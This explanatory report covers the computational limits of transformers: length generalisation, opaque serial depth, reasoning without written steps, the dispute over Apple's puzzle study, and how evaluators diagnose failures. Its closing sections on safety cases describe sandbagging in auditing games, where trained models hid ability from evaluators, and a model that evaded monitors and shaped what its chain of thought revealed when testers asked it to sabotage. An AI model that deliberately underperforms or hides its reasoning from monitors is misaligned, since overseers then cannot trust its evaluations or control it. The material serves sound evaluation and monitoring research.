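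The failures are stronger evidence than the successes. The researchers tried many combinations of network shape and learning rate and, among those that were perfect at the training lengths, chose the one that did best on the longest strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starting points until they had five networks that were also perfect at the training lengths, and they report the best of the five in their main results. If even these networks failed on longer strings, a typical one would too. The successes show only that training can find a general solution, not that it usually does.

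The networks also received no explicit information about each symbol's position. Commercial language models usually receive it, so they may behave differently. Even so, an engineer with a finite-state task, such as checking brackets up to a fixed depth or tracking the stages of a workflow, can now get a useful prediction before training anything.

### No general rule for how long training examples must be

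Even when a C-RASP program exists, the training examples must be long enough to rule out every incorrect program. A formula that computes a sufficient length N from the size of the correct program would help. A developer could then train on strings up to length N and know that a network with no errors on them had learned the right rule.

In March 2026, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no such formula exists, even for programs of depth two, because the required length grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

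Their proof uses polynomial equations whose unknowns are whole numbers. For any such equation, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. For x + y = z, the program checks whether the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's. Multiplication requires extra marker symbols and more elaborate counting. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string.

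Suppose a formula for N existed. One could then find out whether an equation has a solution by running its program on every string of length up to N. If the program differs from one that always outputs "no", it must differ on at least one of these strings. This would settle every such equation, but mathematicians have known since 1970 that no general method can do that.

Some simple equations show how late a difference can appear. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive whole numbers has x = 1,766,319,049. A program that looks for positive solutions of this equation therefore rejects every string shorter than 1.7 billion symbols. A network that learned to always answer "no" would pass any practical test.

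The result assumes that the network can count without limit. Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits. For transformers with fixed precision, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that a sufficient length does exist. This length is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need strings nearly that long. If the length were exactly 2ˢ for a program of size s, a program of size 40 could require strings of about a trillion symbols.

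Both results describe the worst case, and the small transformers trained on 50 symbols show that many tasks need far less. But both also assume a learner that sees every string up to length N and fits them all perfectly. Real training falls short of this, so it can't offer a better guarantee.

A perfect score on inputs up to some length is evidence only about inputs up to that length. The tests should cover the longest inputs the system will receive in use, and the software should refuse longer ones. It also helps to include inputs for which a likely shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. For the single-button lamp, these are odd numbers of presses beyond the training range. Random inputs may contain few such cases if one answer is much more common than the other.

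### Counting the steps in a particular model

Circuit classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced opaque serial depth, a number that applies to one particular model. It is the length of the longest chain of computing steps between two points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens, so the chain covers a single forward pass. If the model writes out its reasoning, each new token starts another chain.

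One step is either an operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, or a simple function of one number, such as ReLU. Adding up many numbers takes several steps, because each step can only combine them in pairs. Four numbers take two steps, and 1,024 take ten.

Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Steps | Depth |
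| --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden layer | One multiplication, one ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | One multiplication, two rounds of addition, one ReLU | 4 |
| Output | One multiplication, two rounds of addition | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

With eight units in each hidden layer instead of four, each of the two sums would take one more round, and the depth would be only 11.

The same method gives these values for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the input.

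| Model | Depth | Depth at the longest input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the largest model's input adds only 20 steps. The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep.

All of these values are upper bounds. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network, with a limit on the number of gates so that a gigantic table of answers doesn't count as a shallow circuit. Finding that circuit is practically impossible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in the network as its engineers designed it. A different circuit might need fewer steps. Their automatic calculator takes seconds instead of hours, but it misses some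 simplifications and gives 14,856 for the largest model.

The result depends on what counts as one step. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* counts any operation on two 32-bit numbers as one step, so several simple steps can merge into one. By this measure, the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the original figure. The depths of two models are comparable only if the same rules apply to both.

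Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that wants companies to disclose the depth of their models, also gives a rule of thumb for standard transformers. With L layers, vectors of length d and inputs of T tokens, the depth is roughly

L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ T + 17).

A model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and inputs of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 steps. Doubling the vector length adds 400 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. By Redwood Research's count, no open model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000.

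### What the number leaves out

Most of the steps in a depth of 8,600 are rounds of addition inside a layer, and finding a single fact may take several layers, so a model with this depth can't necessarily carry out an argument of 8,600 steps. The depth also doesn't measure how many of the available steps a trained model uses.

Some steps counted toward depth contribute nothing to reasoning. By Redwood Research's count, 12,200 steps of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth come from a calculation that repeatedly rescales a group of 16 numbers. The calculation takes about 100 steps, runs twice in each of 61 layers, and uses no learned weights. Redwood Research calls the model's high depth a flaw in the measure.

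The bound rarely rules out a real task, because nobody has proved how many steps most tasks need. The pairing method needs only 20 rounds for a million swaps, so a depth in the thousands excludes very little. Depth is more informative for comparing designs, because some designs increase it enormously.

The table compares several designs for a model with 100 layers, 131,072 tokens and vectors of 8,192 numbers. The relative depths follow from the growth rates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived, which omit constant factors, and from Redwood Research's rule for looped transformers.

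| Design | What lengthens the chain | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard transformer | More layers | 1 |
| Looped transformer, which runs its layers four times per token | More loops | 4 |
| Recurrent network, which passes an internal state from token to token | More tokens | About 570 |
| Model that feeds its internal vectors back in as "thoughts", 1,000 times | More thoughts | 1,000 |
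| Model that stores unreadable vectors in a permanent memory | Every new use | No limit |

The depth limit calculated for a recurrent network can be far too high. Mamba and DeltaNet, two families of recurrent design, usually process tokens one after another, but the same results can be computed in parallel. Redwood Research therefore assigns them only a moderately greater depth than a transformer.

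The rows for "thoughts" and stored vectors assume that people can't read those vectors. To judge whether an intermediate result is readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and whether the model was trained to produce it by imitating human text. Both checks leave room for judgement. If heavy training made a model's written reasoning unintelligible, its tokens might no longer count as readable points, and the depth would rise sharply without any change to the architecture.

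### What models manage without writing anything down

Researchers have also measured how many steps language models can complete before they write their first token. One common test uses a star graph, a set of branches that all start at the same point. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the end of one branch. To answer, the model has to trace that branch back one connection at a time.

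In April 2026, *The Depth Ceiling* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 couldn't get beyond seven such steps with a few worked examples in the prompt. Models often went from perfect scores to random guessing when the branch became one step longer. More training data didn't remove the limit in open models. This pattern looks very much like a network running out of layers.

However, the architecture doesn't require a limit that low, because a network can work in parallel. Each point first finds its predecessor, then its predecessor's predecessor, then the point four steps back, so the distance doubles in every round. Seven steps need three rounds, and 64 steps need six.

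*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (November 2026) changed only the training. Models trained on final answers alone again managed just a few steps. With the same training budget, models that also had to predict each intermediate point managed several times as many. They made these predictions through an added component that the researchers removed after training. The lower step counts were therefore due to training rather than the architecture, like the failures of transformers on multiplication.

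Newer models have also gone well beyond the earlier measurements. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model that OpenAI released in September 2026 on 37 sets of tasks, without letting it write out any reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on ten of them. Its time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. The paper estimates this at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the tests were almost too easy to show the model's limit. The UK AI Security Institute found a time horizon of about 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

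These minutes don't convert into a number of steps, because half an hour of human work might be a long chain of deductions or many small calculations that a transformer can do in parallel. But Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require sequential reasoning, such as looking up one item to find the next. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that the model seemed able to solve hard competition math problems without writing anything down.

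OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6 Astra's architecture, so outsiders can't calculate its depth. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats reports of a looped design as rumours. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, most of the improvement probably comes from training that uses the available steps better. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly, and a factor of two would allow for a model that runs its layers twice.

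An evaluator who measures how long a problem a model can solve without writing out the steps should report the result as a lower bound on what the architecture allows. Before attributing a sudden drop in accuracy to the architecture, it's worth fine-tuning the model on the intermediate steps and repeating the test. If accuracy now drops only on longer problems, the original model had enough layers but hadn't learned to use them.

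## Testing the whole system, with written reasoning and tools

Users rarely depend on a single forward pass. A deployed language model writes many tokens, often searches documents and may run programs, and each of these can compensate for a limit in the network itself.

### What each addition supplies

Written reasoning adds sequential steps, because every new token starts another forward pass. To track the order of five books as they are swapped, a model can write out the order after each swap, so that no pass has to process more than one swap. The extra text takes time and fills the context window, and a mistake in one line carries over to all the later ones.

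Retrieval adds storage by searching a collection of documents and putting the best matches into the prompt, so the weights no longer have to hold the facts. The search and the context window then limit what the system can do. To tell whether the search failed or the model failed to use the result, an evaluator can paste the right document into the prompt by hand. The earlier test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on LIMIT did this, and the model's perfect score suggested that the search was the hard part.

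Code execution lets a system compute exactly. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models solved 1% of problems with many reasoning steps without tools, and 88% (44 of 50) when they could write and run code.

A system can avoid errors that its network would make on its own. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database were correct, the system would give no false answers, but it would leave most questions unanswered.

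### Counting letters

Kalai and colleagues point to one likely reason why DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and DeepSeek-R1 did not. Language models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of eight letters. R1 spelled out the word in its written reasoning, which turned the tokens back into letters.

Even with tokens, the task is possible in a single pass. Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that the number of Ds in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 0 + 0. A network could store the count of every letter in every token and add up the right ones. For 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, that is 2.6 million small numbers, which is very few for a model with about 600 billion weights. V3 therefore probably had the capacity to count letters this way but hadn't learned to.

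Written steps can also contain mistakes that don't show in the final answer. Kalai and colleagues quote a passage of R1's reasoning that spells DEEPSEEK as "D-E-E-P-S-E-K", with an E missing. The count of Ds is still right, but counting the Es in that spelling would give three instead of four.

Boman suggests testing whether an answer depends on the written steps by comparing a direct answer with answers that follow four kinds of text: the model's own reasoning, correct reasoning supplied by the tester, the same correct reasoning with one small mistake, and irrelevant text of the same length. If only correct reasoning helps, its content matters. If irrelevant text helps just as much, the benefit probably comes from the extra computation. If the planted mistake changes nothing, the model may not be using the written steps to get its answer.

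### When written reasoning stops working at greater lengths

Earlier proofs showed that a transformer with enough written reasoning can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that if a model must learn a way of reasoning that stays correct on inputs longer than its training examples, written steps don't take it beyond TC⁰, the class that already limits a single forward pass. Assuming TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with the right weights could track the five books at any length, but training on short examples would not reliably produce those weights.

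The result has three main assumptions. First, the set of tokens stays the same size however long the problem is. Second, the model uses one of the standard ways of marking positions in the text. Third, an idealised learner sees every correct piece of reasoning up to some length and chooses a simple transformer that fits them all. The theorem doesn't establish how far beyond the training length the failures begin, so a model might still manage problems twice as long.

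One obstacle is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Counting presses was not enough to determine the state of the lamp with an "on" button and an "off" button. Writing down the lamp's state after every press, as in "on, on, off, on", doesn't help either, because the model still has to find the last entry.

Kraus and colleagues' remedy is to record only changes, each with its old and new value. The log is then "off to on, on to off, off to on". If the lamp started off, it is on now exactly when "off to on" appears one more time than "on to off". A model can check this by counting.

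The other obstacle is copying from the right place in a text with many repeated parts. A unique label, or signpost, beside each item in the input lets the reasoning refer to item 17, for example, by its label. Longer problems need more labels, so the set of tokens has to grow. With signposts and change logs, the idealised learner can learn any computation a Turing machine can do, and the length of the reasoning grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. Real models have a finite context window, so a finite set of labels is enough for them.

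Kraus and colleagues tested both remedies on transformers with 25 million weights, trained on lengths up to 30. On odd-or-even questions, models with change logs did well at length 60, while models with ordinary written steps failed. On rearrangements of five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding change logs improved the results. These results come from the three best runs, selected partly on longer examples, so they show what training can achieve but not how well it usually works.

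Numbering the items in a prompt's worked examples also generally helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, especially on longer problems. An evaluator whose model fails on long problems should therefore try another format for the reasoning before blaming the architecture. Choosing a format is harder for tasks such as legal analysis, where it may not be obvious which values to record.

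### Apple's puzzles

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows that a single drop in accuracy can have many causes. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step.

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
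- **Checkers Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning skills that generalise to more complex problems.

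### Replies and reruns

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the test design had caused the apparent collapse. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the study had counted these cases as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, long lists of moves could also exceed the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000. Some models stopped early, and their output gave the answer's length as the reason. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

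The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version. The output limit is a weaker explanation. Most models collapsed before nine disks, and a solution for eight takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models stop too early. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks came at around move 40, and stopping early would not explain an error so near the start.

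Two reruns also suggest that output limits did not cause the failures. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi and never ran out. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

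The number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty on River Crossing. The same model solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but it had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle that has very few valid solutions.

### Small errors and hard steps

Small errors compound over a long solution, as in the earlier 20-step task, so the success rate can seem to collapse suddenly as puzzles get larger. At 99% accuracy per move, a model solves the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) in 73% of attempts but the eight-disk puzzle (255 moves) in 8%.

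*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by giving models a simple rule for every move and asking for longer and longer parts of a ten-disk solution. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution would not have helped. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the curve matched what accumulating small random errors would produce.

Shojaee and colleagues had argued against a related explanation because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed at eight disks when the software always chose the most probable token. This removes the randomness in choosing tokens, but the network can still miscalculate a move.

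If small errors are the cause, correcting them at every step should prevent the collapse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for 20 disks. Their system made a separate request for each move, discarded badly formatted answers, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

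1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is 34%. With k = 4, it is 99%. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, using relatively small models that did not write out long reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into steps as given, so the result shows that the system can carry out a solution, but not that it can find one.

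Voting lowers accuracy when a model is usually wrong about a step. If the model is right 40% of the time (p = 0.4), a three-vote lead picks the right answer only 23% of the time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports steps like this in Checkers Jumping. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few positions and almost always right elsewhere. In Tower of Hanoi, its error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step up to 12 disks, which explains why voting works there.

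The hard steps differed from model to model, so the puzzle itself probably doesn't cause them. When answers to a step disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead, which often exposed a bad move. This took o4-mini from 11 to 13 checkers of each colour.

| Proposed cause | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| Unsolvable puzzles | They explain the failures at River Crossing with six or more pairs |
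| The output limit | It rules out a full list for 13 or more disks but doesn't explain failures at eight |
| Models stop too early | This explains some unfinished lists but not early wrong moves |
| Models don't know the method | This is unlikely for Tower of Hanoi, since models write correct programs for it |
| Small errors accumulate | This is the best explanation for Tower of Hanoi |
| A few steps are usually wrong | This is the best explanation for large Checkers Jumping puzzles |
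| The network can't compute a single step | The million correct moves rule this out for Tower of Hanoi |

The collapse is therefore real, but it doesn't show a limit on what the networks can represent. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a sharp collapse on Tower of Hanoi in tests that included the newer models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. These tests predate GPT-6 Astra, so current models may fail only on larger puzzles.

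### Separate missing answers from wrong ones

Much of the dispute could have been avoided if the first results had separated wrong moves, unfinished lists and impossible puzzles. Before judging whether an answer is right, an evaluator should record how the response ended, whether it contains a final answer, whether the scoring software could read that answer, and how long the response was.

In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (July 2026), Yang and Hou collected 2,550 responses from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models to competition mathematics problems and school science questions. Of Qwen's 450 mathematics responses, 49 (11%) reached the 2,048-token limit before giving an answer, compared with 5 of DeepSeek's 300 (2%). None of the science responses did.

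Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens let DeepSeek finish all five responses that had been cut off. Three were correct and two were wrong. A cut-off response could therefore have led to either a correct or a wrong answer, and repeating the question with a higher limit shows which.

The scoring method mattered even more. An automatic scorer put DeepSeek 7.9 percentage points behind Qwen on mathematics. After three AI judges rechecked answers that the scorer might have wrongly rejected, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. But the judges rechecked 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures and only 24 of Qwen's 77, so the new ranking isn't reliable either. A fair comparison requires rechecking the same share of each model's answers, including some that the scorer accepted.

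### Change one stage at a time

After setting aside the missing answers, evaluators need to find where the wrong ones arise. Boman divides a language model's operation into stages and proposes changing one while keeping the others fixed.

| Stage | Possible change | What a difference in accuracy shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenisation | Supply other tokens that spell the same text | The model is sensitive to how the software splits the text |
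| Computation | Replace or remove chosen values inside the network | Those values affect the error |
| Decoding | Keep the probabilities but change how the software picks a token | The choice of token contributes to the error |
| Written reasoning | Insert, remove or corrupt some steps | Later computation depends on the written text |

The size of each effect is the error rate before the change minus the error rate after it. If supplying a correct spelling reduces letter-counting errors from 40% to 15%, the effect is 25 percentage points. When the software picks tokens at random, both rates should be averages over repeated samples.

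A large effect doesn't prove that the error began at that stage, because a correct spelling in the reasoning might make up for a difficulty that tokenisation caused. Writing the word with spaces, as "D E E P S E E K", is easy but changes the text as well as the tokens. A stricter test supplies different tokens for the same text, which many commercial services don't allow. Boman reports no experiments, so the method's accuracy is unknown.

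### Add instructions until performance falls

A system that handles each instruction correctly may still fail when it receives many at once. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) measured this with texts of random words and rules for replacing some of them. For example, if the rules are "river becomes lamp" and "stone becomes glass", and the text is "cloud river table stone chair", the right answer is "cloud lamp table glass chair". A model can get this wrong in three ways.

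| Error | Example |
| --- | --- |
| It loses its place | "cloud lamp glass chair" |
| It carries out a rule wrongly | "cloud lamp table stone chair" |
| It applies a rule to a word that no rule covers (a misfire) | "cloud lamp lamp glass chair" |

To tell these apart, the scoring software first aligns the answer with the correct text, so that one missing word doesn't make every later word look wrong. The expected share of correct positions is then

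S · [d·H + (1 − d)·(1 − F)],

where S is the share of positions where the model keeps its place, d is the share of words that the rules cover, H is the probability of a correct replacement, and F is the probability of a misfire. With S = 0.9, d = 0.2, H = 0.8 and F = 0.01, the result is 86%. Perfect rule-following would raise it only to 89%, while never losing the place would raise it to 95%. An engineer who saw only the total might work on the wrong problem.

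This happened in an earlier version of the test, which compared answers line by line and seemed to show GPT-4o mini often breaking rules. After the lines were aligned, at most 16% of those apparent failures were wrong replacements made when the model had kept its place. Most of the others occurred because the model lost its place or the old scoring method failed to match the lines.

Kutomanov tested seven small or inexpensive models and estimated how many rules each could handle before its chance of making a correct replacement fell to 50%. The estimates ranged from 10 rules for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 36 for GPT-4o mini. The models ranked differently when the load was the length of the output rather than the number of rules. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni could handle about 34 rules, compared with 17 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but its replacement accuracy fell to 50% after about 840 words of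 output, compared with about 39,000 for Ultra.

Kutomanov calls the number of rules "instruction capacity", but this number measures a trained model's performance, and different training might raise it. An accuracy of one half is also far too low for most uses. An evaluator should set the threshold that the application needs, separately increase the number of instructions, the length of the text and the share of affected words, and record the three types of error at each level. The evaluator should then repeat the test with the deployed system's tools, because a short program can make any number of replacements while keeping track of its position in the text.

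## What capacity limits mean for safety evaluation

Developers test new models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems. When a model fails such a test, the developer may cite the failure as a reason to release it. The strength of that reasoning depends on whether the developer has correctly identified why the model failed, which may be limited capacity, weak testing, or the model holding back.

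### How an inability argument works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft have long used them. An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the model being unable to cause serious harm, even without any safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out its standard premises, which amount to the following:

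1. Testers have found the ways in which users, or the system itself, could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The testers have designed proxy tasks that any system capable of those plans would pass.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will still fail after any learning or modification during deployment.
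6. The testers are about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system are.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply this scheme to cyberattacks. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are puzzles in which the solver exploits a security flaw to find hidden text. Testers first measure how well people at different skill levels do without the model. If the model can't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer argues that this scenario poses no unacceptable risk. The argument fails if the puzzles are a poor guide to real attacks, and Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead testers to pick tasks the model does badly on.

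*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that a developer could, in principle, also base an inability argument on an understanding of the system instead of on tests. Limits on depth and storage would be natural evidence for such an argument. But nobody has proved how many sequential steps a real cyberattack needs, so in practice inability arguments depend on tests.

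### What fine-tuning adds

Goemans and colleagues divide under-elicitation, the failure to bring out a model's full ability, into two kinds: ordinary under-elicitation, where testers don't try hard enough, and sandbagging, where the model deliberately does worse than it could. For the most serious threats, Goemans and colleagues want testers to improve prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain and no failures with innocent causes remain.

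A model that already has a skill usually needs fine-tuning on only a few demonstrations to start using it, so a failure that persists after fine-tuning is stronger evidence of inability than a failure under prompting alone. It still isn't proof, because the demonstrations may follow a method the model can't learn even though it could succeed with another. Training may also fail to converge or to carry over to new examples, and a government attacker may have better data than the testers. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for these possibilities.

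Refusal differs from inability, since a model that declines a request may be able to fulfil it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) blurs this distinction by treating two claims as the same kind of capability argument. The first is that a system can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies it, and the second is that training makes it refuse forbidden requests. Only the first is a claim about inability, because further training can undo a refusal.

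### What evaluators could detect in the auditing games

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested how well evaluators can tell a lack of ability from hidden ability. One team prepared ten language models, some of which scored lower on certain tests than they were able to. A second team had to identify those models without knowing how the first team had made them.

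The first five models were an easy trial. The evaluators caught one of the two that held back, became moderately suspicious of the other, and cleared all three honest ones. The other five were much harder to judge. The evaluators had 160 person-hours to study these models without training them, then 80 more in which fine-tuning was allowed. The table gives the evaluators' estimates of the chance that each model was holding back.

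| Model | True state | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Held back on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Under the game's rules, one verdict was right before training and two afterwards. The rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the evaluators were probably less certain than their estimates implied. Even so, in their report after the first phase, they recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment.

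With Yew, the evaluators made the opposite mistake and suspected deceit when the model had a real limit. Yew was a copy of a small model with 8 billion weights, plus extra layers that passed their input on unchanged, so it looked larger but was no more capable. The evaluators had the original model for comparison, but Yew's inflated weight count led them to expect more from it, and they grew suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed.

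The methods differed greatly in value:

- **Reading transcripts** found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised many false alarms about honest models.
- **Changing the prompt** raised the scores of some honest models more than Cedar's.
- **Probes**, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values, correctly signalled deception in Cedar. They also gave false alarms, and the evaluators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which probe results varied by model and carried over poorly between types of deception.
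- **Adding noise to the weights**, which the researchers tried after the game, raised the best score by an average of 9% on tasks where a model held back and 4% where it didn't. The overlap was too large for a reliable verdict.
- **Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration** of the tested task restored the full performance of both models that held back.

The evaluators ran out of time to try the last method on Oak's weak test. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, although it had been hiding only about 13. Training on a different task revealed Cedar's ability but not Oak's, so the demonstration has to come from the task being tested.

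A gain doesn't prove that a model was holding back, because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

This ambiguity matters less than it seems for an inability argument. If one demonstration is enough to produce a dangerous skill, the third premise is false, whether the model was hiding the skill or had just learned to use it. Taylor and colleagues likewise advise developers to focus on removing possible sandbagging by training on the tested task, because detecting sandbagging is harder.

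The evidence comes from ten models and one team of evaluators, and both models that held back in the main game came from the same original model. Researchers had trained those two to hold back, and it might be harder to get full performance from models that do so without such training. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas for open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write a correct demonstration.

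### Elicitation in the system cards of 2026

To distinguish refusal from inability, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, one without the usual training to refuse. According to the model's July 2026 system card (the developer's published test results), that version was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own, and the finished model refused to try.

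Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 bases part of its argument on a comparison, stating that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's larger models. This saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of the larger models carries over to the smaller one. The argument also requires the smaller model to be no better at any dangerous skill, which a lower average score doesn't guarantee.

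Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate mistakes and similar signs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic calling this check "lightweight". Even a perfect grader would have a 37% chance of missing behaviour that occurs in one transcript in 1,000. The check would also miss behaviour that leaves no visible signs, such as Cedar's.

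OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This is evidence that the model can do this under instruction, not that it does so unprompted. Even so, a transcript with no signs of deliberate underperformance is only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

OpenAI no longer makes such a claim about cyberattacks. Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to measured abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that once a system crossed a dangerous threshold, its developer would have to argue that the ability won't cause unacceptable harm. OpenAI's case now depends on refusals, monitoring and tighter security.

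The cause of a weakness also affects how long it will last. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, says that model is weaker at cyber offence and biology partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Such a gap comes from missing training data, so someone with the weights and suitable examples might close it by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would not remove a true capacity limit, but tools or written reasoning might still get around it.

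### Depth as a safety margin

Some safety researchers would like to preserve the limit on how many sequential steps a standard transformer can carry out per token. Any plan that takes more steps has to pass through written text, where a monitor can read it. The limit therefore protects users, as long as hard and dangerous reasoning exceeds it.

Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of steps between readable points, rules out very little of what a model could do without writing anything down. Tests of that ability give only lower bounds, so models may be able to do more than the tests show.

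OpenAI's findings on Astra partly support the argument. The model is better than its predecessor at controlling what its chain of thought reveals, and it sometimes evaded monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and therefore thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that take less reasoning. This is consistent with harder tasks still needing readable steps. However, the safety margin shrinks as models learn to do more reasoning in a single pass.

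Architecture could remove it faster. In September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) called on AI companies to do three things:

- report the opaque serial depth of all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including internal prototypes,
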